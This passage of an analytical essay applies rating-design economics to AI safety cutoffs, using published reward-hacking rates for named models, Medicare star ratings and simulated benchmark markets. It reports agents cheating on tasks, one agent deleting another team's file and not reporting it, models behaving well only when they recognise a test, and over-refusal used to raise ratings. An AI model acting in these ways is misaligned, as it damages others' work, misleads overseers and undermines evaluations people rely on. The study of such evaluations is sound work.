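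The best cutoff depends on the skew of the quality distribution. With an exponential distribution, where most firms are mediocre and a few are excellent, only the top 20% should get the better rating. On eBay, where most sellers are good and a minority are bad, about two thirds should get it.

Each extra band adds less value than the last, so even a small cost for finer ratings can justify using fewer bands. *Labels* (2026) proves a version of this for a designer who pays more for finer labels. Suppose everyone in a narrow range at the bottom of the scale gets the same free default label. As that range narrows, the value lost shrinks faster than the cost saved. Under a mild condition on costs, some pooling at the bottom is therefore always better than certifying everyone precisely. A safety regulator could give the worst models one common label and spend its testing budget on the others.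 This argument doesn't apply at the top of the scale, where pooling a narrow range saves much less.

### What changes when supply isn't linear

If supply is convex, output responds more strongly to price when the price is already high. Overrating a firm then does more damage than underrating it by the same amount, because the overrated firm expands a lot. The upper band should therefore be harder to enter. Hopenhayn and Saeedi show that for log-concave densities, every cutoff lies above its k-means value. If supply is concave, every cutoff moves down instead.

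The best place for the cutoff depends on how easily firms can change their output. If they can't change it, a rating is useful only for removing products nobody should buy, so the cutoff belongs near the bottom. If every firm can supply any amount at the same constant cost, the best firm should serve everybody, so the cutoff belongs at the top.

AI is probably closer to the second extreme. A developer that serves a model over the internet can take on many more customers at a similar cost per customer, at least until it runs short of chips, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. This suggests a higher cutoff than k-means would give. But Hopenhayn and Saeedi also find that the k-means rule applies again under Cournot competition, in which a limited number of firms with the same constant cost each decide how much to sell. So the right cutoff depends on how AI developers compete, which would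 be hard for a regulator to establish.

The curvature of supply also determines who benefits. With linear supply, prices rise and fall exactly with expected quality, so buyers as a group gain nothing from ratings and sellers get the whole surplus. Buyers gain if supply is convex and lose if it is concave. Entry can change this, because higher profits attract new firms, which push prices down. If all potential entrants are alike before they enter, buyers get the entire gain.

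None of these calculations includes harm to outsiders. They also treat product quality as fixed, although developers may build different models once they know where the cutoffs are.

### Five rates, then twelve

Gray Swan, the security company behind the Frontier Hazard Tracker, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test case in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

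Five of the published rates are 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The k-means rule puts the first three in one band and the last two in the other. The bands average 4.3% and 56.9%, and the cutoff is midway between them, at about 31%. The two bands account for 97% of the variance in these five rates.

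That figure is too favorable, because the five rates come mostly from the ends of the ranking. The test covered 20 models, and Gray Swan's summary and Faisal's report together give twelve rates: 0.8, 1.1, 4.1, 4.1, 8.0, 14.1, 16.6, 18.6, 19.5, 44.1, 50.9 and 62.8%.

| Number of bands | Best division of the twelve rates | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8–19.5, 44.1–62.8 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.8–8.0, 14.1–19.5, 44.1–62.8 | 95% |
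| 4 | 0.8–8.0, 14.1–19.5, 44.1–50.9, 62.8 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.8–4.1, 8.0, 14.1–19.5, 44.1–50.9, 62.8 | 99% |

The other eight models could lower these shares. Two of them are open-weight models with rates between 16.6% and 44.1%, so they may fall in the apparent gap. If both had rates of 30%, the best two bands for the resulting fourteen models would capture only 75%.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover any of these cases. It assumes a log-concave density, which has one peak, but the five rates form two clusters, which makes two bands work especially well. It also assumes a very large number of firms. With only 20 models, a regulator could print every score on a single page, so the case for a short scale depends on how people use the scores.

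### What 97% leaves out

The better band in the five-model example runs from 0.8% to 8.0%, a tenfold difference. Over 1,000 tasks like those in the test, a deployer should expect about 8 cases of cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra and 80 from Gemini 4 Neon. This difference accounts for little of the variance because both rates are far below those of the two worst models.

In the theorem, buyers spread their purchases over all the firms, and a rating moves some sales from one firm to another. Someone who picks a single model needs a different measure. Suppose a deployer must choose one of the five models and cares only about cheating. Without ratings, it picks at random and gets an average cheating rate of 25.3%. With two bands, it picks at random from the better band and gets an average of 4.3%. With exact scores, it gets 0.8%. The bands therefore give 86% of the possible improvement, which is less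 than the variance suggests.

This deployer would do better if the regulator put GPT-6.2 Astra alone in the top band and the other four models below it. Those two bands would give the deployer all of the improvement, although they would capture only 22% of the variance. This is again the case of perfectly elastic supply, in which everybody should use the best product.

Deployers also care about price and capability, so they won't all choose the same model. The ranking for cheating also doesn't carry over to other risks. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A band based on one test can therefore group models that differ on the risk a deployer cares about.

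### Cutting where users' requirements lie

Variance gives the same weight to a five-point difference anywhere on the scale. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) drops that assumption. Its designer has a fixed number of ratings and a payoff that depends on the average quality people expect from each rating. When the payoff curve bends upward throughout, so that information is always useful, the best bands are intervals with a property called dual expectations. Each band's average weights quality levels by how common they are. Each cutoff is also an average, taken over the range between the averages of the two bands it separates, but weighted by how sharply the payoff curve bends at each point.

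This rule is easier to understand if users have minimum scores, as in the earlier adoption example, and each user who adopts a model above their minimum gains the difference. The bend in total user benefit at any score is then proportional to the number of users whose minimum is that score. So each cutoff should equal the average minimum of the users whose minimums fall between the two band averages, because only they adopt from the upper band but not from the lower one. When these users adopt a model right at the cutoff, the gains of those with lower minimums equal the losses of those with higher minimums.

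In an invented case, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the regulator has two bands. If users' minimums are also spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best cutoff is 50, the same as k-means gives. If the minimums are instead spread evenly from 60 to 100, the best cutoff rises to 73.3. The band averages are then 36.7 and 86.7. The users whose decision depends on the band have minimums from 60 to 86.7, and these average 73.3.

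The regulator should therefore make the bands narrower where models are common and where users' requirements are concentrated. Lyu and colleagues show that if both distributions are log-concave, the bands are narrowest around one point on the scale and get steadily wider on either side. They see the same pattern in many energy-efficiency labels. For agents that handle payments, the narrow bands may belong below a 5% cheating rate, even if most of the variance lies far above it.

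Bands can also be drawn for both simplicity and persuasion. Lyu and colleagues find that when the payoff curve is S-shaped, as it was for the regulator that wanted more adoption, the best bands are still intervals and a modified version of the same rule applies. With more complicated curves, the best scheme may give the same rating to models from separate parts of the scale.

### Bands by rank

All these rules require the regulator to know the distribution of quality, and some also require it to know what users want. In *Simple and Robust Quality Disclosure*, Agrawal, Feng and Tang (2026) ask what a platform can guarantee if it must choose a rule before knowing either. Their answer is quantile bands, which group products by rank (such as "top 10%") instead of by score.

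In the model, a platform discloses the quality of one seller's product, and the seller then sets the price that earns the most. The measure is the seller's worst-case revenue as a share of what a fully informed designer could achieve. With no information, this share can be as low as 50%. With two bands, the best rule separates the top 30% from the rest and guarantees 77%. With five bands, the guarantee is 91.7%.

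The higher bands should be narrower. For bands that run from quantile a to quantile b, counted from the worst product up, the best possible revenue can exceed the actual revenue by at most this factor:

largest value, over all bands, of 1 + (b − a) / (1 + √(1 − b))²

In the worst case, all the loss comes from a single band. If that band is low on the scale, the products above it still earn their full revenue, so the loss is a smaller share of the total. Nothing lies above the top band, so the regulator should keep that band narrow. Equal bands are simpler but somewhat worse: with n bands the factor is 1 + 1/n, so five equal bands guarantee only 83%.

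With five bands and 20 models, the best rule would put about two models in the top band and three, four, five and six in the bands below. With two bands, about six models would get the better rating. In Gray Swan's test, the best six models cheated in at most 4.1% of runs, but splitting the twelve rates by k-means would also put a model that cheated in 19.5% of runs in the better band.

The guarantee of Agrawal and colleagues concerns a seller's revenue, which a safety regulator has no reason to maximise. A high rank also doesn't show that a model is safe enough. But their analysis does reveal a weakness of fixed cutoffs. If a platform doesn't know the distribution, it can't guarantee more than half of the best revenue with a finite number of cutoffs, wherever it places them, because all the products might lie in the same band. It could guarantee as much by publishing nothing.

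### Fixed cutoffs when the frontier moves

Faisal's figures show how fast a cutoff for AI models can go out of date. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, while the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. These comparisons aren't perfect, since a model called Flash may have been built for speed and low cost.

Suppose the regulator fixed its cutoff at 31%, which is also the k-means cutoff for the twelve rates, and developers then withdrew the three models above it. Every remaining model would get the better rating, so users could not use the rating to choose among them. If the regulator ran k-means again on the remaining nine, the cutoff would fall to about 10%. The new bands would capture 89% of the variance among the nine, but Claude Opus 5 would drop to the lower band without having changed, as can happen under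 AILuminate's relative grades. A deployer who had promised to use only top-rated models would then have to replace it.

Relative cutoffs suit someone who has to pick a model today, while fixed cutoffs suit a hospital or an insurer whose requirement doesn't depend on the other models available. Relative cutoffs can also hide a decline in safety, because some models would still be in the top band if every model on the market got worse. A developer could also improve its main model's relative standing by releasing several poor ones.

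Users' requirements determine how far the cutoff should move when the market changes. In the invented example with minimums between 60 and 100, suppose the worst models disappear and scores are now spread evenly from 50 to 100. The average score rises by 25 points, and k-means would raise the cutoff by the same amount, from 50 to 75. But the best cutoff for these users rises only from 73.3 to 75. A regulator that knows what its users need can therefore keep its cutoffs unchanged for much longer than one that looks only at the models.

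A regulator could fix its cutoffs for a period, such as a year, and put the version of the cutoffs on the label. If too many models reach the highest band, it could add a stricter one above it and leave the old cutoffs in place. Deployers with existing contracts could then keep relying on the old standard, and people choosing a new model could use the new band to distinguish among the top models.

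### Measurement error is a different reason

Small differences between scores are often just noise, which people might also give as a reason to use bands. This argument is weaker than it looks, and it doesn't involve persuasion, since the regulator isn't trying to change anyone's choice.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan's test ran each variant of a scenario five times, so 25 scenarios give at least 125 runs per model. With 125 independent runs, a measured rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/125), which is about 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5. Its published range of 1.2% to 7.8% fits this rough calculation well. The same formula can be used to check which models the test can distinguish. By convention, a difference should be about twice its standard error to be treated as established.

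| Rates compared | Difference in points | Standard error of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% and 1.1% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4.1% and 8.0% | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% and 4.1% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 50.9% and 62.8% | 11.9 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.8% and 8.0% | 7.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 19.5% and 44.1% | 24.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 |

Most neighbouring models are too close to tell apart. But the test separates 0.8% from 8.0%, so the tenfold difference within the better band is probably real. Gray Swan could make all these comparisons more precise by doing more runs or by comparing models scenario by scenario.

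Even when models' scores are too close to rank reliably, a band is no more useful than a score to a user who reasons correctly. As with exact ratings, the user can work out the band from the score, so a score published with its error range gives them at least as much information as a band based on the same test, however noisy the test is. A Bayesian user gives a noisy score less weight and stays closer to the prior.

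The extra detail can be useful. A model measured at 4.1% is not reliably better than one measured at 8.0%, but if the user has no other information, there is about a 90% chance that it really cheats less, so it is the better choice for someone who has to pick one. If a single band covered both models, that person would have only a 50% chance of picking the one that cheats less.

Bands also add error at the cutoff. Suppose a model truly cheats in 4.1% of runs and the regulator approves anything below 5%. In a test of 125 runs, the model would fail about three times in ten. A user who saw a score of 5.3% with its error range would know that the model had narrowly missed the cutoff, but a user who saw only "below standard" couldn't distinguish it from a model that cheats in 60% of runs. Noise justifies bands only if people read too much into small differences and ignore the error range.

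The error range covers only chance variation within one test. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the normal instructions and in 8.5% with a strict warning that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. For four models, the warnings sometimes increased cheating. An older test, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, found that models such as OpenAI's o3 were similarly sensitive to small changes in wording.

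A change of wording can thus move a rate by more than the width of several of the bands above, and repeating the test with the same wording would not reveal this. A deployer whose instructions differ from the regulator's may get a model that behaves as if it belonged in another band. The regulator could test each model under several sets of instructions and publish the results separately, so that deployers could find the results for the instructions closest to their own.

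Better measurement may well matter more than the number of bands. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups of two sellers and two buyers traded with and without certification. Accurate certification raised the groups' average profit before certification fees, but the fees cancelled out the gain. Noisy certification did not raise profits even before fees, and it left the groups worse off after them.

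## How developers respond to bands

The calculations so far treat each model's safety as fixed. Once buyers act on a rating, developers have a reason to change what they build, so the regulator's choice of cutoff also affects how safe the next models will be. Some of the developers' responses make their models safer, while others only improve test results.

### Why developers stop just above the cutoff

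Suppose a regulator approves every model with a safety score of at least 60 and publishes nothing else. A developer that could reach 75 gains nothing from the last 15 points because buyers can't see them, so it will stop at 60 if those points take any extra money or work. A developer whose model scores 55 has a strong reason to raise its score by five points. Both end up at the cutoff, which economists call bunching.

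Buyers who understand this can work out that an approved model scores about 60, so they learn almost as much from the label as they would from the exact score. When quality was fixed, coarse ratings hid useful information because models in the same band differed, but here developers have removed most of those differences themselves.

*Optimal quality certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) treats the regulator's choice as a delegation problem, in which a manager gives an employee a list of permitted actions to choose from. Developers only have reason to produce the lowest score in each band, so a regulator that chooses cutoffs is in effect choosing a list of safety levels. Under standard assumptions, the best scheme is either pass-fail or "quality assurance", a minimum standard with exact quality published for models that meet it.

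In an invented example, buyers pay a developer one unit for each point of safety they expect from its model. A score of s costs the developer s²/(2θ), where θ measures how good it is at safety work. If the regulator publishes exact scores, the developer earns s − s²/(2θ), which is highest at s = θ. If the regulator says only whether the model reaches a cutoff c, a developer that falls short earns nothing, because buyers know it had no reason to make any effort. A developer will therefore aim for c as long as c − c²/(2θ) isn't negative, which means c can be at most 2θ. A cutoff can therefore lead a developer to reach a score up to twice as high as it would if exact scores were published.

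The table shows outcomes for three developers of similar ability and for three of very different ability. Developers that are indifferent between options do what the regulator prefers.

| Rule | Scores if θ = 25, 30, 35 | Average | Scores if θ = 10, 30, 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score | 25, 30, 35 | 30 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 |
| Pass-fail at 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 20 |
| Fail below 20, exact scores above | 25, 30, 35 | 30 | 20, 30, 50 | 33.3 |
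| Pass-fail at 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 33.3 |
| Pass-fail at 60 | 0, 60, 60 | 40 | 0, 60, 60 | 40 |
| Cutoffs at 20, 40 and 60 | 20, 40, 40 | 33.3 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 |

A single cutoff works very well when developers are alike, because the regulator can set it near the limit of what they will all accept. Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, says that Zapechelnyuk's conditions for pass-fail also require small differences in ability, and derives broader conditions. Xiao finds that pass-fail gives the highest average quality if abilities are concentrated towards the top of the range. If abilities peak in the middle, a minimum standard with exact scores above it does better. If there are two peaks, the best scale may have a high pass, a low pass and a fail.

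The average can mislead a safety regulator. When developers are very different, a pass-fail cutoff at 60 raises the average from 30 to 40, but the weakest developer makes no effort. The higher average isn't worth that if most of the harm comes from the worst model on the market. Cutoffs at 20, 40 and 60 produce the same average and lead every developer to build a safer model than it would under exact scores. But the regulator would have to know the developers' costs quite well to find those three cutoffs.

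The regulator also needs a reason to want more safety than buyers will pay for. In the example, a developer with θ = 30 makes a profit of 15 if the regulator publishes exact scores, and nothing if it has to reach 60, because the extra 30 points cost more than they are worth to buyers. Xiao notes that full disclosure is best for a principal who wants exactly what the agent wants. With AI, the obvious reason to want more safety is external harm. Bands here make the models themselves safer, whereas in the earlier examples they could only steer people away from harmful models.

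### Noisy tests keep developers further from the edge

Developers can't stop exactly at the cutoff if they don't know what the test result will be. In the earlier example, the regulator uses a 125-run test and approves models measured below a 5% cheating rate. A developer that wants a 95% chance of approval has to bring its model's true rate down to about 2.6%. If the regulator used 1,250 runs, a true rate of 4.1% would be low enough. A regulator that makes its test more precise may therefore get less safe models, unless it also lowers the cutoff.

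eBay provides some evidence that developers would use the extra precision. *Designing Quality Certificates* studies a redesign of eBay's certificate for sellers, which dropped most buyer reports from the criteria and added administrative data. Sellers have more control over such data, and after the change they could target their effort more precisely at the threshold. Buyers valued the certificate more in markets where the administrative data agreed more closely with buyers' own reports. Automated safety tests probably resemble the administrative data in this respect. A developer can run a similar test many times before the official one and stop work once it is confident of passing.

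If developers can retake the official test, they can exploit its noise by repeating it until their model passes. A model that truly cheats in 8% of runs has about a 12% chance of getting under the 5% cutoff in one attempt, and a 47% chance of doing so at least once in five. The regulator could limit the number of attempts or combine the results of all of them.

### Evidence from health insurance

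*Quality Disclosure and Regulation* (Vatter, 2025) is the most thorough study of how firms respond to a public rating. It examines Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who qualify for Medicare. Medicare is the American public insurance programme for retirees and disabled people. The government rates each Medicare Advantage plan from one to five stars, in half-star steps. Vatter estimates that a simple redesign of the stars would increase total welfare by the equivalent of 3.7 monthly premiums. More than half of the gain would come from better plans rather than better-informed choices. A pass-or-fail certificate would achieve 98% of the redesign's welfare.

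Vatter's 2022 draft of *Quality Disclosure and Regulation* combines records of every plan from 2009 to 2019 with a survey that follows about 15,000 beneficiaries a year. Vatter also reconstructed each year's scoring formula from a decade of official announcements, and could reproduce the published stars exactly. Officials kept changing the weights and adding or removing some of the more than 60 measures behind the stars, so he could observe how people and insurers reacted to the changes.

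New enrollees were about 20% more likely to choose a five-star plan than an otherwise equivalent two-star one, and the strength of that preference depended on what the formula rewarded that year. To study the insurers, Vatter looked at measures that officials had collected before counting them towards the stars. He compared plans that stood to lose stars on a newly counted measure with plans that already did well on it; the two groups had moved in parallel until the change. Within a year, plans that would have got two stars on the measure closed about 30% of the gap between the two-star and five-star thresholds, and those that would have got three closed about 19%.

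This is good evidence that firms quickly improve what a rating measures. The welfare figures are less direct. Vatter fitted a model of how people choose plans and how insurers set prices and invest in quality, then used it to calculate what would happen under star rating systems that nobody has tried.

*What's behind that five-star rating?* (2023), Vatter's summary for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, shows how much the predictions depend on insurers' responses. The redesign raises the threshold for two stars so far that 62.6% of plans would have failed at their existing quality. Once insurers respond, the predicted share falls to 26.5%. The 2022 draft also compares the redesign with full disclosure. If quality couldn't change, full disclosure would produce about 58% more welfare than the coarse stars, but when insurers adjust quality, the coarse stars produce 7% more.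 The draft's headline results were somewhat lower than the published ones, but the comparison shows why a regulator that treats quality as fixed can reach the wrong conclusion.

Some of the gain from coarse ratings may not carry over to AI. Insurers underinvest in quality because they have market power. They consider what an improvement is worth to customers who might leave and ignore what it is worth to those who would stay anyway. Two firms had 90% of enrollment in the average county. In the draft, the advantage of coarse ratings disappears once a market has about five competitors. The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI developers, so market power is probably a weaker argument for bands in AI than in health insurance. Harm to outsiders could justify bands instead, because more competition doesn't make developers pay for it, but Vatter's estimates don't measure that harm.

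Vatter's draft also finds that how a rating combines different measures matters more than how many steps its scale has. An insurer looks for the cheapest way to gain a star, whether or not its customers care about the improvement. Developers could do the same with a safety index. Under the earlier weights, which count refusals twice as much as harmless answers, a developer raises its score whenever it gains one point on refusals and loses fewer than two on harmless answers. The rating then improves even though the model gets worse for users who would rather keep those answers.

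### Effort that only buys the label

Whitmeyer's *Labels* assumes that each sender, here a developer with a model, has a fixed quality. Effort doesn't improve the model and serves only to show which label it deserves. In AI, this effort could mean tuning a model to the format of a test or writing long submissions for the assessors. It is easier for developers of better models. The designer wants to give users valuable information while keeping this effort low.

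Suppose the regulator sets one cutoff. The upper label is worth more to a developer than the lower one, and Whitmeyer measures the difference as a jump in the private prize. To keep models below the cutoff from getting the upper label, the regulator has to make it so demanding that a model right at the cutoff would spend the whole jump on it. Better models then have to meet the same requirement, though each unit of effort costs them less. Adding up what they all spend gives the cost of the distinction:

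cost = prize jump × L(q), where L(q) = (cost factors of all models above the cutoff, added up) / (cost factor of the model at the cutoff)

Here q is the share of models below the cutoff, and the sum in L(q) is scaled so that the whole market equals 1. Whitmeyer calls L(q) the mimicry pressure. It is zero at the top of the scale, where no models remain above the cutoff.

For a worked example, let quality be spread evenly from 0 to 1 and let the prize for a label equal the average quality m of the models that get it. A unit of effort costs a model of quality x an amount S = 2 − x. Users get a value of k × m², where a higher k means that information is worth more to them compared with what developers spend. The mimicry pressure is then

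L(q) = (1 − q)(3 − q) / (2(2 − q))

With two equal bands, the average qualities are 0.25 and 0.75, so the jump is 0.5. A model at the cutoff has a cost factor of 1.5, so the upper label must require 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 of a unit of effort. Models above the cutoff have an average cost factor of 1.25, so they spend an average of 0.417 each. They make up half the market, so the average cost across all models is 0.208. The formula gives the same result, since L(0.5) is 0.417.

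Full certification has a tiny jump at every point of the scale, so its cost is the area under L(q) from 0 to 1, which is 3/4 − (ln 2)/2, or about 0.403. The average prize is 0.5 under any rule, so developers as a group would spend about four fifths of what they win.

| Rule | Value to users | Cost of effort | Value minus cost when k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0.250k | 0 | 1.50 |
| Two equal bands | 0.3125k | 0.208 | 1.67 |
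| Full certification | 0.333k | 0.403 | 1.60 |
| Bottom half in one band, exact scores above | 0.323k | 0.214 | 1.72 |

If the regulator had only the first three options, it should choose two bands when k is between about 3.3 and 9.4. Below that range the information isn't worth the effort it causes, and above it full certification is best. But the fourth rule is better than two bands throughout this range. It causes hardly any more effort, because mimicry pressure is low in the upper half of the scale, and it gives users much of the detail that two bands leave out. The best bottom band under the fourth rule covers the worst 51% of models at k = 6 and about 27% at k = 20.

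A requirement at the bottom of the scale also raises the requirement for every better model. If the regulator starts from full certification and puts only the worst 10% of models in one band, this saves 0.0375 in effort, and users lose less than 0.001 if k is 10. Putting only the best 10% in one band instead causes users the same loss but saves just 0.00007. *Labels* shows that a small bottom band is also better than full certification when the developer with the best label takes the whole prize, which may be closer to a market in which most buyers want the top-rated model.

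Every developer gets the lowest label by default, without having to do anything. To get a higher rating, a developer has to complete an entry step, which is demanding enough that developers at the cutoff are indifferent between completing it and keeping the default label. The regulator then certifies the exact quality of each model above the cutoff. An AI regulator could follow this design by testing in detail only the models whose developers apply.

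Whitmeyer also proves a result that favors a scale made up only of bands. If there is some width δ such that splitting any range of the scale narrower than δ into two always does more harm than good, then every optimal rating has at most 1 + 2/δ categories. This condition is demanding, and it fails in the worked example at every k for which any rating is worth having, because in the upper part of the scale the value of finer information to users outweighs the extra effort. So *Labels* gives a stronger argument for grouping the worst models together than for replacing all scores with bands.

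Bands also change how much effort each developer makes. With two bands, the developer of a model right at the cutoff makes an effort of 0.50, compared with 0.43 under full certification. The effort of the best model's developer falls from 0.69 to 0.33, and developers of models in the lower band make no effort. A regulator worried about gaming could therefore concentrate its checks on the models just above a cutoff.

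### When safety work has uncertain results

Safety work doesn't always succeed, and this changes how well a cutoff motivates developers. In the first example, buyers treated a developer that narrowly missed the cutoff as if it had done nothing. If some developers work hard but miss the cutoff through bad luck, buyers will think better of developers that miss it, so developers lose less by failing.

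*Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) models an agent who chooses how much effort to make, a rater who observes a noisy indicator of that effort, and buyers who pay what they expect the result to be worth given the rating. If more effort makes higher results steadily more likely relative to lower ones, full disclosure produces the most effort, because giving different results the same rating can only flatten the reward for a better one. Many kinds of safety work plausibly meet this condition, so the finding is a serious objection to using cutoffs to motivate developers.

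Bands can reward care when it changes the spread of results. Suppose a model may be worth 0, 50 or 100 to buyers. A careless developer gets each result a third of the time, while a careful one gets 50 in 60% of cases and each extreme in 20%. Both average 50, so exact ratings don't reward care. If the regulator instead puts models worth 50 and 100 in the same upper band, and buyers expect developers to be careful, a model in that band is worth (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 100)/0.8 = 62.5 to them. A careful developer reaches the upper band 80% of the time and earns 50 on average, while a careless one reaches it two thirds of the time and earns 41.7.

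Now suppose the regulator wants developers to try a new safety method that could work very well or fail completely. The new method gives each of the three results a third of the time, while the cautious approach gives 50 in 60% of cases. The regulator should then pool 0 and 50 in one band, so that failure costs the developer less. If buyers expect developers to try the method, a developer that does earns 50 on average, and a cautious one earns 40. Saeedi and Shourideh prove more generally that the rater should pool the top results when effort makes extreme results less common, and the bottom results when effort makes extremes more common. Routine work, such as finding and fixing known failures, probably makes extreme results less common, while research on new methods probably makes them more common.

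They also consider window dressing, which improves the indicator without adding any value. In their model, an agent divides its effort between window dressing and productive work. If high results are consistently a stronger sign of one of these than low results are, the best rating pools one end of the scale and reveals the rest. Which end it pools depends on how each type of effort affects the results and how burdensome it is. For AI, moving from 60% to 90% on a safety test plausibly takes real improvement, while moving from 99% to 99.9% mostly takes familiarity with the test. That would be a reason to use a single band at the top. *Labels* recommends pooling the bottom because it considers only the burden of effort, so a regulator would have to decide whether that burden or window dressing is the worse problem in its market.

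Saeedi and Shourideh find that a fixed division of the scale is best among ratings that never favor a worse result over a better one. Their current results therefore don't support adding randomness to the ratings themselves, which people sometimes suggest so that nobody can aim at a cutoff. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that randomness can help when one of their assumptions fails, for example because effort determines the indicator exactly. Xiao finds that random ratings can also help when a few agents are far more able than the rest, because a test that sometimes confuses low quality with high quality can give weaker agents more reason to try. This benefit has nothing to do with manipulation. None of these results counts against drawing test questions at random, which makes the questions harder to predict but doesn't change the rule that turns scores into bands.

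### Secret questions in a simulated market

The usual defence against developers who train their models for a test is to keep some questions secret, as AILuminate does with half of its prompts. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated how well this works once developers, customers and investors all respond to the scores. Their simulated market has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers, and runs for 40 monthly rounds with up to 13 benchmarks.

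Each developer's model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and safety, and each benchmark weights them differently. Developers don't know the exact weights, but they learn about them from their scores and invest accordingly. Consumers choose partly by the scores, but their satisfaction depends on the abilities they need. Large language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in one set of runs, while in another the decisions followed fixed rules.

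The main outcome Dave and colleagues measured was the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it most closely matches. When they replaced fully public benchmarks with fully private ones, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened on these three in all ten runs with language models. With fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine.

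Keeping test questions private can backfire, as the clinical benchmark shows. The benchmark is supposed to measure mostly knowledge, but in the simulation its private questions put somewhat more weight on reasoning than the public ones did. Developers had already improved their models' reasoning because other benchmarks rewarded it, so their clinical scores rose even though the models had become no better for people who needed clinical knowledge. A regulator should therefore check that its private questions measure the same thing as its public ones.

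This is weak evidence about real developers. Dave and colleagues built the difference between public and private weights into the simulation and present the results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. With fixed rules, between 93% and 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same models with different weights, so secrecy hardly changed what developers built. The language models that played developers had no instructions to work out the private weights, and real companies might well try. The result also depends on whose satisfaction counts. When the researchers looked only at consumers who care a lot about safety, the gap switched between shrinking and widening on four of the 13 benchmarks. The simulated evaluator publishes scores, so the simulation doesn't test how developers behave around a cutoff between bands.

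### Models that recognise a test

Even when test questions are secret, a model may detect that it is being tested. SIEPR mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of firms manipulating a public measure. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being officially tested and reduced emissions only then. An AI model could do something similar without anyone planning it. If a developer keeps training a model until it behaves well in tests, the model may learn to behave well only when a task looks like a test. Some recent models write in their reasoning that a task may be a test.

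Suppose a model cheats in 20% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises three quarters of the test runs, its measured rate is 5%. Another model cheats in 6% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. The regulator would rank the first model as safer, although it cheats more than three times as often in ordinary use. More test runs would make the regulator more confident in this ranking without correcting it.

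The models in Kouremetis's runs may have cheated less after the strict warning because it was a clearer instruction, so the drop isn't evidence that they recognised a test. To check for this, a regulator could make the same task look like a test in one run and an ordinary customer's request in another, then compare the results. It could also check ratings against incident reports and, where the law allows, records of real use.

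Bands give some developers more reason to improve their model's measured rate and others less. A developer whose model is just below a cutoff gains a lot from a small improvement in the measured rate and may not look closely at where the improvement came from. A developer whose model is far above the cutoff gains less from an improvement than it would if the regulator published exact scores.

### Which responses make models safer

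A developer's response to bands is useful effort if it makes the model safer in ordinary use, including on tasks that the test doesn't cover, and gaming if it only improves the rating. Many responses fall in between.

| What the developer does | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Trains the model so that it also behaves better on unfamiliar tasks | Safer |
| Adds a filter and keeps it in the product | Safer for everyone who uses the filtered version |
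| Refuses more harmless requests along with the harmful ones | Perhaps slightly safer, but less useful |
| Trains on questions like those in the public practice set | Safer only if the improvement carries over to other questions |
| Tests many versions and submits the one with the luckiest result | Little or no change |
| Rewards good behaviour only in situations that look like tests | No safer, and buyers may take more risks |
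| Gives the rater false information | No change |

Adding a filter is a real improvement for a deployer who keeps it, as with the filtered Mistral models that AILuminate graded. But a developer would be gaming the grade if it submitted the filtered system and then sold the model without the filter under the same grade.

Training on practice questions is harder to judge, but the regulator can compare results on the public questions with results on new ones that cover the same hazards. If a model's rate of harmful responses falls from 10% to 2% on both sets, its developer has probably made it safer. If the rate falls to 2% on the public questions but is still 9% on the new ones, the developer has mostly taught it to handle the public questions.

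False information matters most for ratings that grade companies. SIEPR describes how Columbia University misrepresented its quality to *U.S. News & World Report*, which then moved it from second place to eighteenth in its ranking and finally removed it. The Future of Life Institute faces a similar risk because it relies partly on developers' survey answers. A regulator that runs its own tests avoids this risk, but it must still check that the model it receives is the one the developer sells. After approval, it could buy access as any customer would and repeat some of the tests, starting with the models closest to the cutoff.

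## Whether users notice and act on ratings

Persuasion theory assumes that every user sees the rating, knows the rule behind it and updates their beliefs correctly. Most of the evidence on whether real people do this comes from ratings of restaurants and refrigerators, though Medicare's star ratings did influence some people's choice of plan.

### How much safety matters to people who choose an AI model

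There is little evidence on this, and neither of the two closest choice experiments showed anyone a safety rating.

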